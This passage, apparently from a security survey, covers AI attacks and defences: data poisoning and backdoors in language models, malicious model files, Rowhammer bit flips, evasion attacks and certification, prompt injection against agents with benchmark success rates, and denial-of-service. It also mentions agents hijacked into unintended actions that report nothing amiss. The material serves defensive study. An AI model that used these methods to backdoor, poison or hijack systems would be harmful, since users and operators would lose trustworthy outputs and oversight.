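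Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor in their pretrained models would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that frontier models are much larger than any in the experiment, and cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach one a complex routine for stealing data.

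### Subtler payloads and later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous payload, a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. They compared two triggers, a rare string of characters and an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

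Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens took about 500,000 documents. The largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the file path, and on 10.5% of those with the rare string. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. Documents that stated the rule in plain prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, which is bad for defenders because plain prose is harder to filter.

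Much smaller doses had little effect. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, and with 250 documents the attack never succeeded in five runs across three model sizes. Neither a fixed count nor a fixed share of documents predicts the results in between well. With 50,000 documents, the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion parameters but only 0.8% in the one with 4 billion. Hu and colleagues ran each of these smaller doses only once, and even at the full dose, repeated runs of the same design differed widely. The finding that the number of documents needed is nearly constant therefore seems well supported for simple payloads in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it has little support for payloads that must survive the process of turning a model into an agent.

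Studies also disagree about how well later clean training removes the effects of poisoning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose of poisoned data, clean fine-tuning left less than 15% of the effect in the two largest models and about 40% in the smallest. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Clean preference training hardly affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which persisted better in larger models.

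One possible explanation is that a preference between two companies has no trigger, so clean training on ordinary conversations updates the same weights and reverses the change. That training may never change the link between a file path and a command. If so, a developer can't assume that later training has removed a backdoor and would have to test for the particular behaviour.

### Getting documents in and filtering them out

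An attacker also has to get the documents into a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections for about $60. Some of the web domains the collections linked to had expired, so anyone could buy them and change the pictures.

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where an attacker can plant text without owning the website. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the software that extracts text from web pages, and 5.5% of the affected pages then passed a public set of quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. To get 250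 documents through, an attacker would have to go through about 190,000 pages, of which only some 6,500 would have comments, and automated commenting software could do this. The attacker may need more pages than that, since the researchers posted nothing on real websites and some sites block automated comments.

Some people already feed bad data to AI developers openly, to protest the scraping of websites. The service Poison Fountain sends AI companies' web crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters mostly look at a document's form and don't check whether it is correct. Another tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and a trivial change of punctuation raised the share of its output that survived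 filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that ran such tools, and one page had reached FineWeb, a published training set. This is good evidence that hostile text gets into training data, but weak evidence that it harms any model, because scattered errors lack the consistent link between trigger and payload that a backdoor needs.

Besides filtering, developers can keep a provenance record of where each document came from and when, ideally with a fingerprint of its content. If someone buys an expired domain and swaps its pictures after the developer has checked them, the new pictures won't match the recorded fingerprints. This check won't catch a page that was bad from the start, but if the developer discovers one, the record helps them find and remove everything else from the same source.

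Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Mixing in clean data can also weaken poisoning, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) points out that the defender needs enough data they can trust. The paper also describes an attack that can survive data-level defences.

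Alber and colleagues applied their defence to the model's output, checking its answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, although about a fifth of its alarms were false. It works whatever the cause of the error, but only for claims the database covers.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A buyer who can't inspect the training data can still search the model for backdoors. One method, trigger inversion, uses the model's weights to look for a pattern that makes it switch to suspicious output. The search is easier when the trigger is short and the buyer has some idea what that output might be. A file path that occurs in everyday work is harder to find than a strange symbol.

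*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat any practical search. In one construction, an attacker who trains a classifier builds in a check for a digital signature. The classifier works normally unless an input carries a valid signature, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. Only the holder of the private key can produce such inputs, so a tester who sends queries would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor. Someone who examined the model's structure might still find the check.

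The second construction is harder to guard against. It applies to certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, even an inspector with the weights and training data could not tell the resulting model from one trained honestly. The proof doesn't cover the way developers train large language models. It also assumes that the attacker does the training, as when a hospital hires an outside firm, and it doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without first finding it.

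An attacker who can only supply training examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. To install such a backdoor, the attacker must get the model to learn the rule from those examples. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Otherwise, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

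The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and there may be none until someone uses the backdoor. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for approving a model before release.

### Malicious model files and packages

Attackers can also tamper with a model after training. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data, and those instructions can include arbitrary code. Anyone who loads such a file runs the code, even if they never use the model.

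In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models containing hidden code on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. When someone loaded either file, the code opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine. The uploader had used an unusual compression format, and the site's scanner did not flag the files. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of the technique than a working attack. Hugging Face removed the files after ReversingLabs reported them.

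Model formats that store only numbers prevent attacks that run code hidden in the file, but they don't help if the numbers themselves are bad. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often build on pre-trained models that others have shared. A signature protects these researchers only if they know whose signature to expect, since an impostor can validly sign their own file.

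People also share adapters, small files of extra weights that adapt a large model to a particular task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that an attack using five poisoned examples succeeded about 96% of the time on a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 25% on one with 1.5 billion. The adapters remained accurate on clean inputs, so trying one out before installing it would not have revealed the problem.

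Software packages need the same care, because their code runs with the privileges of the program that loads them. An organisation can check a package's signature, but that gives no protection if an attacker has taken over the maintainer's signing key. It can also stay on a version it has reviewed, though this delays security fixes, and the attacks on LiteLLM and Langflow showed how much harm a delay can do.

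### Flipped bits in memory

A program normally checks the signature on a model's weights when it loads them. The weights then stay in the graphics processor's memory, and changing them there does not change the signed file.

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Reading certain rows many thousands of times in quick succession can drain charge from a neighbouring row until one of its bits flips, an effect known as Rowhammer. The chip regularly restores the charges, so an attacker has to work fast. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory. The attack produced eight flips across four memory banks, and a single well-placed flip reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%.

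The damage comes from the way computers store fractions. The models used a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction m. For ordinary values, the weight is

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m ÷ 1024)

A weight of 0.05 is about 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so E is 10, or 01010 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, E becomes 11010, which is 26. The weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹¹, or about 3,277, which is 65,536 times its previous value. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would change the weight by only about 0.00003.

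Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. When one weight is in the thousands and the others are well below one, a single term can swamp the rest of the sum. The next layer receives this huge number as an input and passes the distortion on. Most weights are small, so their first exponent bit is 0 and a flip there makes them far larger. A model that stores its weights as 8-bit integers is less fragile, because no single flip can change a value by more than about half of its range. (Bit flips and poisoned data can also slow a model down, which is a form of denial of service.)

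For the attack to work, the attacker must be able to run code on the same graphics processor as the victim and get the victim's weights into a vulnerable part of its memory, and error correction must be switched off. The triage assistant runs on processors shared with other customers, so it might meet the first condition.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. Typical versions can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but if more bits flip, they may miss the error or correct the wrong bit. Some cloud customers can turn error correction off, and may want to because it can slow the graphics card and take up memory. Nvidia recommends error correction as the main protection against Rowhammer, but *GPUThor* (2026) concludes that it is not a secure defence. The paper reports an attack that caused up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks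 on graphics processors, which makes it more likely that several will land in the same block.

A supplier can avoid the problem by giving each customer a separate processor, at a higher price. It can also periodically recompute the fingerprint of the weights in memory, or regularly test the model on a few cases with known answers. These tests would quickly reveal a flip that ruins the whole network, but would probably miss one that plants a backdoor. Lin and colleagues note that other researchers have also planted backdoors by flipping bits.

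## Inputs that mislead a running system

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data or weights can often still influence its inputs. The model's files stay exactly as the developer signed them, so artefact integrity holds, but behavioural integrity fails because the output serves the attacker. The main technique is evasion (altering an input so that the model gives a wrong output) for image classifiers and similar models, and prompt injection for language models.

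### Evasion and average accuracy

Suppose a classifier f gives the right label for an input x. An evasion attack looks for a change δ that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The L∞ norm is the biggest change to any single number in the input, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary distance between the original input and the altered one. The L0 norm is the count of numbers that changed, however large each change was. The limit is a rough substitute for requiring that a person would still see the same picture.

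RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist evasion, tests them on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and in the main test an attacker may change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A classifier trained in the ordinary way correctly labels 94.78% of the pictures when they are unaltered and 0.00% when they are attacked.

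Both figures can be true because average accuracy is measured on pictures that nobody chose to cause an error. As an invented example, a classifier multiplies each of a picture's 3,072 numbers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. If random noise moves every number up or down by 8/255, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can move every number in the harmful direction, which shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.96. A cat picture with a total of 0.5 would still be classified correctly under almost any random noise of this size, but the attack would push its total below zero.

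An attacker can use a neural network's gradients to work out which way to move each number in the input. Attackers who can't see the weights can query the model instead, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Practising on an imitation of the model often works too, because separately trained models tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

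### Cameras and other sensors

In these experiments, the attacker edits the numbers that enter the model. Someone who wants to mislead a system through its camera has to change the scene in front of it, and the change must still work at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and within the limits of the camera. Researchers therefore design a single pattern to work across many simulated views.

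Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid a face recognition system or pass as somebody else, and another misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Object detectors are harder to mislead than classifiers because a detector examines a sign in many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and the attack has to succeed in several of them. A sound recording altered to mislead a speech recogniser has a similar problem outside the laboratory because the room and the microphone change the sound again.

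There is much less evidence of such attacks outside research. The prominent real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues discuss involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware, and none involves a road sign. The face recognition cases were crude. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits. The 80,000 figure doesn't show how many succeeded. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

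A face scanner is probably an easier and more profitable target than a moving car. A fraudster can stand close to the camera, choose the moment, try again after a failure and make money from a success. A sticker on a road sign has to work on any car that passes, from a changing distance, and brings the attacker no obvious profit. An attack on cars is therefore more plausible from someone who wants to cause harm than from an ordinary criminal.

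The formal definition is too narrow to cover wigs and stickers. A sticker changes a small part of the picture by far more than the limit of 8 steps per number, so a high score on that leaderboard test gives little assurance about stickers.

### Adversarial training

Defences against misleading inputs have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and another that defeated 13 defences with attacks adapted to each. Accuracy fell below 2% for four published defences on RobustBench under the benchmark's standard set of attacks.

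Adversarial training has held up better. At each training step, the developer attacks the model, finds a damaging change within the limit, and trains on the altered example with its correct label. In symbols, the developer looks for weights that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

where y is the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the loss on x alone. The extra attack makes each step more expensive, and the model usually becomes less accurate on unaltered pictures. On RobustBench, an influential version from 2018 had 87.14% accuracy on clean pictures and 44.04% under attack. By late 2020 the best entry, which trained on extra data, had reached 91.10% and 65.87%.

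Progress since then looks slower. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party page, lists only three of the leaderboard's results. The best is 71.1%, for a method from 2023, though the actual record may be higher. A model with this score mislabels almost three in ten tiny pictures under attack, even though the task has only ten possible answers. The scores are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack could lower them.

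### Certified robustness through randomised smoothing

A robustness certificate rules out every attack within a stated distance of the input, including attacks that nobody has invented. Randomised smoothing produces one for almost any classifier. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method and Cohen and colleagues improved it.

The owner makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system's answer is the label that comes up most often. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the attacker's alteration has an L2 norm smaller than

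R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 0.9 it gives about 1.28, and for 0.1 about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. In the worst case, an alteration of size d lowers the leading label's probability from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). When d is 0.64, d/σ is 1.28, so the probability falls to Φ(0), which is 0.5. The runner-up's probability can then be at most 0.5, so the leading label stays ahead for any alteration smaller than 0.64.

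On pictures like those in CIFAR-10, with numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1, an L2 distance of 0.64 lets an attacker change every number by about 3 steps out of 255. Changing every number by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so this certificate would not cover the leaderboard's main test. Extending it to that distance with the same noise would require the classifier to choose the leading label on more than 99.9% of the copies. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also lowers accuracy by hiding detail the classifier needs.

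The owner can only estimate pA and pB from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence. If the sample is 1,000 copies, each answer requires 1,000 runs of the model, which makes the service easier to overload.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Each certificate covers only one input, and some inputs have none. Rotating an image or covering part of it with a sticker can easily exceed the certified radius. A certificate also doesn't rule out poisoned training data, because a backdoored classifier can have certificates for its wrong answers. Certificates don't transfer well to text instructions, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

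### Authority and content

Hospital staff would treat "Cancel this afternoon's scans" as an order if it came from the head of radiology, but not if it appeared in a patient's letter. Language models can't reliably separate authority from content in this way, because both reach them as one run of text, and prompt injection exploits that.

In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override the builder's rules. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts the text in a web page, email or document that the system will read while working for someone else, who may never see it. If a member of staff plants an instruction in the triage assistant's guideline store, the attack is indirect, and the victims are the nurse and the patients. A relative could also dictate the text to an honest paramedic.

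Because the triage assistant has a booking tool, injected text could fill both CT scanners with unnecessary scans as well as show the nurse a wrong grade. Much recent testing therefore looks at what agents do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, in which participants try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make unintended payments. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that the organisers also wanted to know whether an attacker could do this without the user noticing. An agent that books a needless scan and then reports that everything went normally is more dangerous than one that mentions the booking.

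An agent can also go wrong without obeying a planted instruction. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed with a reader in August 2026 that one exploit he had described wasn't a classic prompt injection. The agent hadn't followed any instruction from the malicious website, and the environment it was working in had led to the exploit. A defence that only checks for hidden commands would miss such cases.

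### Success rates measured in 2026

The success rate of prompt injection depends on the task, the number of attempts, the defences and how success is defined. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, illustrate how much it can vary. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's own tests. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* gives a result from LivePI, a benchmark of indirect attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers direct attacks by Cisco, which sells security products.

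| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Indirect, operating a screen | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Indirect, operating a screen | within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Indirect, operating a screen | within 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
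| Indirect, LivePI | model without added defences | 10.7% | Wizwand |
| Direct, single message | model without added defences | 3.6% | SC Media |
| Direct, conversation of several turns | model without added defences | 16.2% | SC Media |

Someone who read only the first row would think the problem solved. The other rows describe the same model, and on screen tasks a persistent attacker got through more often than not, even with the safeguards on. (How such rates grow with the number of attempts matters for any security assessment.)

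Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison of models from Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, based on a benchmark of indirect attacks that Gray Swan built. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that the test used 1,130 distinct attacks across 28 scenarios. Anthropic published this comparison itself, and its models came out ahead.

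Independent results give a different leader. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 78 model releases, using benchmarks whose contents are private. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Gray Swan now refers to version 2.0 of its benchmark, so these figures may not be comparable with those from July.

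Safeguards around a model can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. The Space Lab reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, 3.70% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. With safeguards, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, though the true rate could still be about 2%. One safeguard checks what the model reads for signs of prompt injection, and another reviews risky actions before the software carries them out. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

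The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), a language model that read the records counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while fixed rules counted 15.4% of the same attacks. Neither figure includes all the harm, because attacks also stopped agents from finishing their work. By the language model's judgement, GPT-4o-mini's rate of useful task completion fell from 77.5% to 62.6% under attack.

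Developers can report much better results against direct attacks than against indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the two tests are comparable, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. A hospital whose assistant reads documents from many sources should pay more attention to the score for indirect injection.

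### Defences and what they cost

Developers train models to resist prompt injections by collecting successful attacks and rewarding the model when it ignores them. Collecting more attacks doesn't always make the model more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small language model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. In the worst of four comparisons, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the extra examples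 taught the model little.

Their alternative rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, though attackers who revised their text about 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The training did not visibly reduce the model's usefulness, as it completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before.

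A filter outside the model removes suspicious text before the model reads it. In the same study, a filter called PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks of one kind than the specially trained agent. But it threw away whole documents, including information the agent needed, and the agent finished only 16.19% of its tasks. For the user, that is close to a denial of service. A milder option is to leave the text in place and mark it as untrusted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses such marking, which it calls spotlighting. The agent keeps the information, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

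Privilege separation applies the rule, reported by David C, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Software outside the model controls which tools each piece of text may influence. PYMNTS describes a Microsoft system, FIDES, that does this through information-flow control. Such systems generally label data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the model produces from untrusted data inherits the untrusted label. The software then blocks sensitive tools from running on untrusted output. This rule holds however persuasive the injected text is, provided the labels are correct and the software has no faults.

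Under a strict version of the rule, the triage assistant would need human confirmation for every CT booking, because every input includes guidelines that several staff members can edit. The assistant would then no longer save time on those bookings. The hospital could recover some of that time by having a second clinician approve each change to the guidelines, which would justify treating them as trusted. It could also split the work between two models. The first would read the notes and guidelines but could return only a scan type from a short list, or "none". Ordinary software would check that answer and pass it to the second model, which has the booking tool but never sees the original text. An attacker could still cause one wrong scan for one patient, but couldn't make the assistant cancel other patients' bookings.

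Limits on tools fail if a permitted action is harmful. The blog SuperAlign describes how security researchers got Anthropic's Cowork agent to send out private data: its sandbox restricted where it could connect, but one of the allowed connections was enough for the theft. For a system with consequential tools, privilege separation still seems the best foundation, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Training and filters are useful additions, and they matter most where narrow permissions would make the agent useless.

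### Are newer models harder to mislead?

Comparing headline attack success rates across years can make progress look larger or smaller than it is. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks in an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases within ten attempts. The July 2026 figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts came from different attacks, so the drop may overstate the improvement. In coding tests, Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts without safeguards, while VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The later test used an attacker that adapts to the model, so the apparent decline may only reflect a harder test.

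The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence, since both models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Familiarity with similar attacks might explain part of the fall. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave the leading developers the attack data for their own models. A developer can train on that data, and its next model may then resist similar attacks without being much safer against a new kind.

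NIST reports that attacks in the contest that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This pattern fits better with the view that some models are harder to mislead across a wide range of attacks than with the view that the models differ only in which attacks their developers had seen.

Attackers have still succeeded in every contest. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that an earlier contest produced violations in about 4% of chats. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded. The two contests had different rules and models, so the small difference between these rates doesn't measure progress, but it also doesn't suggest that determined people have run out of successful attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used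 robustness tests, so those tests can no longer show whether its models are improving.

The best recent models therefore seem harder to mislead with known kinds of attack, but a recent release date doesn't reliably indicate resistance. GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than GPT-5.5 on the July benchmark, at 20.0% against 20.8%, and the Nemotron model that failed 94.3% of the time was among the latest that Gray Swan had tested. A model's settings can also matter more than its age. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the 88% success rate of multi-turn attacks, and that users get the more vulnerable version by default.

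## Denial of service against AI systems

An AI system can give correct answers and still fail its users if the answers arrive too late, cost too much or never arrive. An attacker can cause this by flooding the system until honest users can't reach it, by making individual requests take far more computation to process, or by getting the system to refuse legitimate work.

### Flooding and work amplification

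In November 2023, ChatGPT had a series of outages. OpenAI blamed abnormal traffic of the kind seen in a distributed denial-of-service attack, where many machines send requests at once. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. Floods like this work against any website. They use up network bandwidth or the limited number of connections a server can keep open, and the requests don't have to reach the model. Operators respond by filtering traffic, limiting requests from each sender and keeping spare capacity.

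*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys a different method, work amplification, in which a request causes far more computation than a comparable harmless one. Each request is well formed and of normal size, so it can pass filters that count requests or measure their length.

Among older attacks, algorithmic-complexity attacks are the most similar to denial of service against AI systems. Many programs store data in a hash table, which uses a formula to assign each item to a slot so that the program can find it quickly. If an attacker submits a web form with 10,000 field names that the formula assigns to the same slot, the program has to compare each new name with all the earlier ones, which takes about 50 million comparisons instead of roughly 10,000. Many neural networks also do more work on some inputs than on others, and the inputs that require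 more work don't necessarily look unusual.

Researchers measure the effect with an amplification factor:

amplification = work under attack ÷ typical work on comparable harmless inputs

"Work" can mean time, energy, arithmetic operations or tokens, and a tenfold rise in one doesn't imply a tenfold rise in another. The factor also depends heavily on the harmless inputs in the denominator, so it can be huge simply because the system normally does very little work.

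### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known early attack of this kind in 2021. They called their inputs sponge examples because the inputs soak up energy and time. According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples often increased language models' energy use and running time about 30-fold, and in one test a cloud translation service took 6 seconds instead of 1 millisecond.

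Most of the effect on language models came from longer text. Some inputs break into unusually many tokens, and some lead the model to write a longer output. Many units in a neural network output exactly zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Sponge examples also make fewer units output zero, so these chips skip fewer multiplications and use more energy.

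The evidence for the second mechanism is weaker. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip these multiplications, so the attack has no energy saving to remove. A later study of image classifiers found an energy increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results. Poisoning had a larger effect in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros, where an attacker who controlled 5–15% of the training updates raised the trained model's energy use by up to 57%. This could matter for a battery-powered sensor, but a company with a chatbot has more reason to worry about long outputs.

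### Extra boxes and false objects

An object detector, such as the one in a self-driving car, first proposes many boxes that might contain an object. Several boxes usually surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident one and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Common implementations compare boxes in pairs, so doubling the number of boxes can roughly quadruple the work.

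An attack called Groundswell alters an image so that the detector proposes about 19,000 boxes instead of 101. The number of possible pairs of boxes rises from about 5,000 to 180 million, but Gu and colleagues report that total processing time rose only 2.7 times, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Graphics processors compare many pairs at once, and the rest of the detector takes as long as before. The attack also damaged integrity, because the detector kept only 18% of its original detections. Under a stealthier version of the attack, the detector kept 64% and took 24.0 milliseconds.

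An attacker can also slow NMS by changing the model's weights. One team used Rowhammer, the memory fault described earlier, to flip 31 bits that affect NMS. They reported that detection took up to 71.6 milliseconds longer, a slowdown of 20.4 times.

After detection, a tracker matches the new boxes with objects from earlier frames. With M tracked objects and N new boxes, it typically scores M × N possible matches. False objects stay on the tracker's list for some frames after they vanish, so the list can keep growing. In one test of the SlowTrack attack, the list grew from an average of 20.5 objects to 1,677.7, and tracking took about 43 times as long, rising from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds.

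SlowTrack's creators had reported a far larger slowdown of the tracker, 453.8 times on average, but the whole camera system slowed by only 28.4 times. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor A, the total time grows by a factor of

1 + f × (A − 1)

provided the stages run one after another and the others don't change. SlowTrack's two averages would fit if tracking normally took about 6% of the time. A figure for one stage therefore says little about the system until somebody measures how much of the total that stage accounts for.

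Some newer detectors have no NMS step, but the tracker that processes their output can still be overloaded. An attack called TrackFlood did this with three such detectors while leaving their own running time almost unchanged. Small changes to the image increased the total running time by 9% to 47% with one common tracker. Changes four times as large increased it up to 13.5-fold with a different tracker.

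### Networks that skip computation

Engineers save computing time by building networks that do less work on easy inputs. An early-exit network, for example, stops partway through if the confidence of its prediction is high enough. An attacker can alter an input to keep that confidence too low, so that the network has to run to the end.

In one test of the DeepSloth attack, a small device ran the first part of an early-exit network and sent uncertain cases to the cloud, which ran the remainder. The attack made the device send nearly all inputs to the cloud and raised the average response time to about 11 milliseconds on each of two image collections. The normal time was 0.5 milliseconds on one collection and 7.4 on the other, so response time rose by a factor of 22 on the first and 1.5 on the second. A buyer comparing such results should ask for the times as well as the ratio.

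Many large language models save computation by dividing part of the network into "experts" and sending each token to only a few of them. Operators often place the experts on different processors. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that uses repetitive text to send every token to the same experts, which overloads some processors while others sit idle. The attack roughly tripled the response time of the model Mixtral-8x7B.

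### Longer answers and longer reasoning

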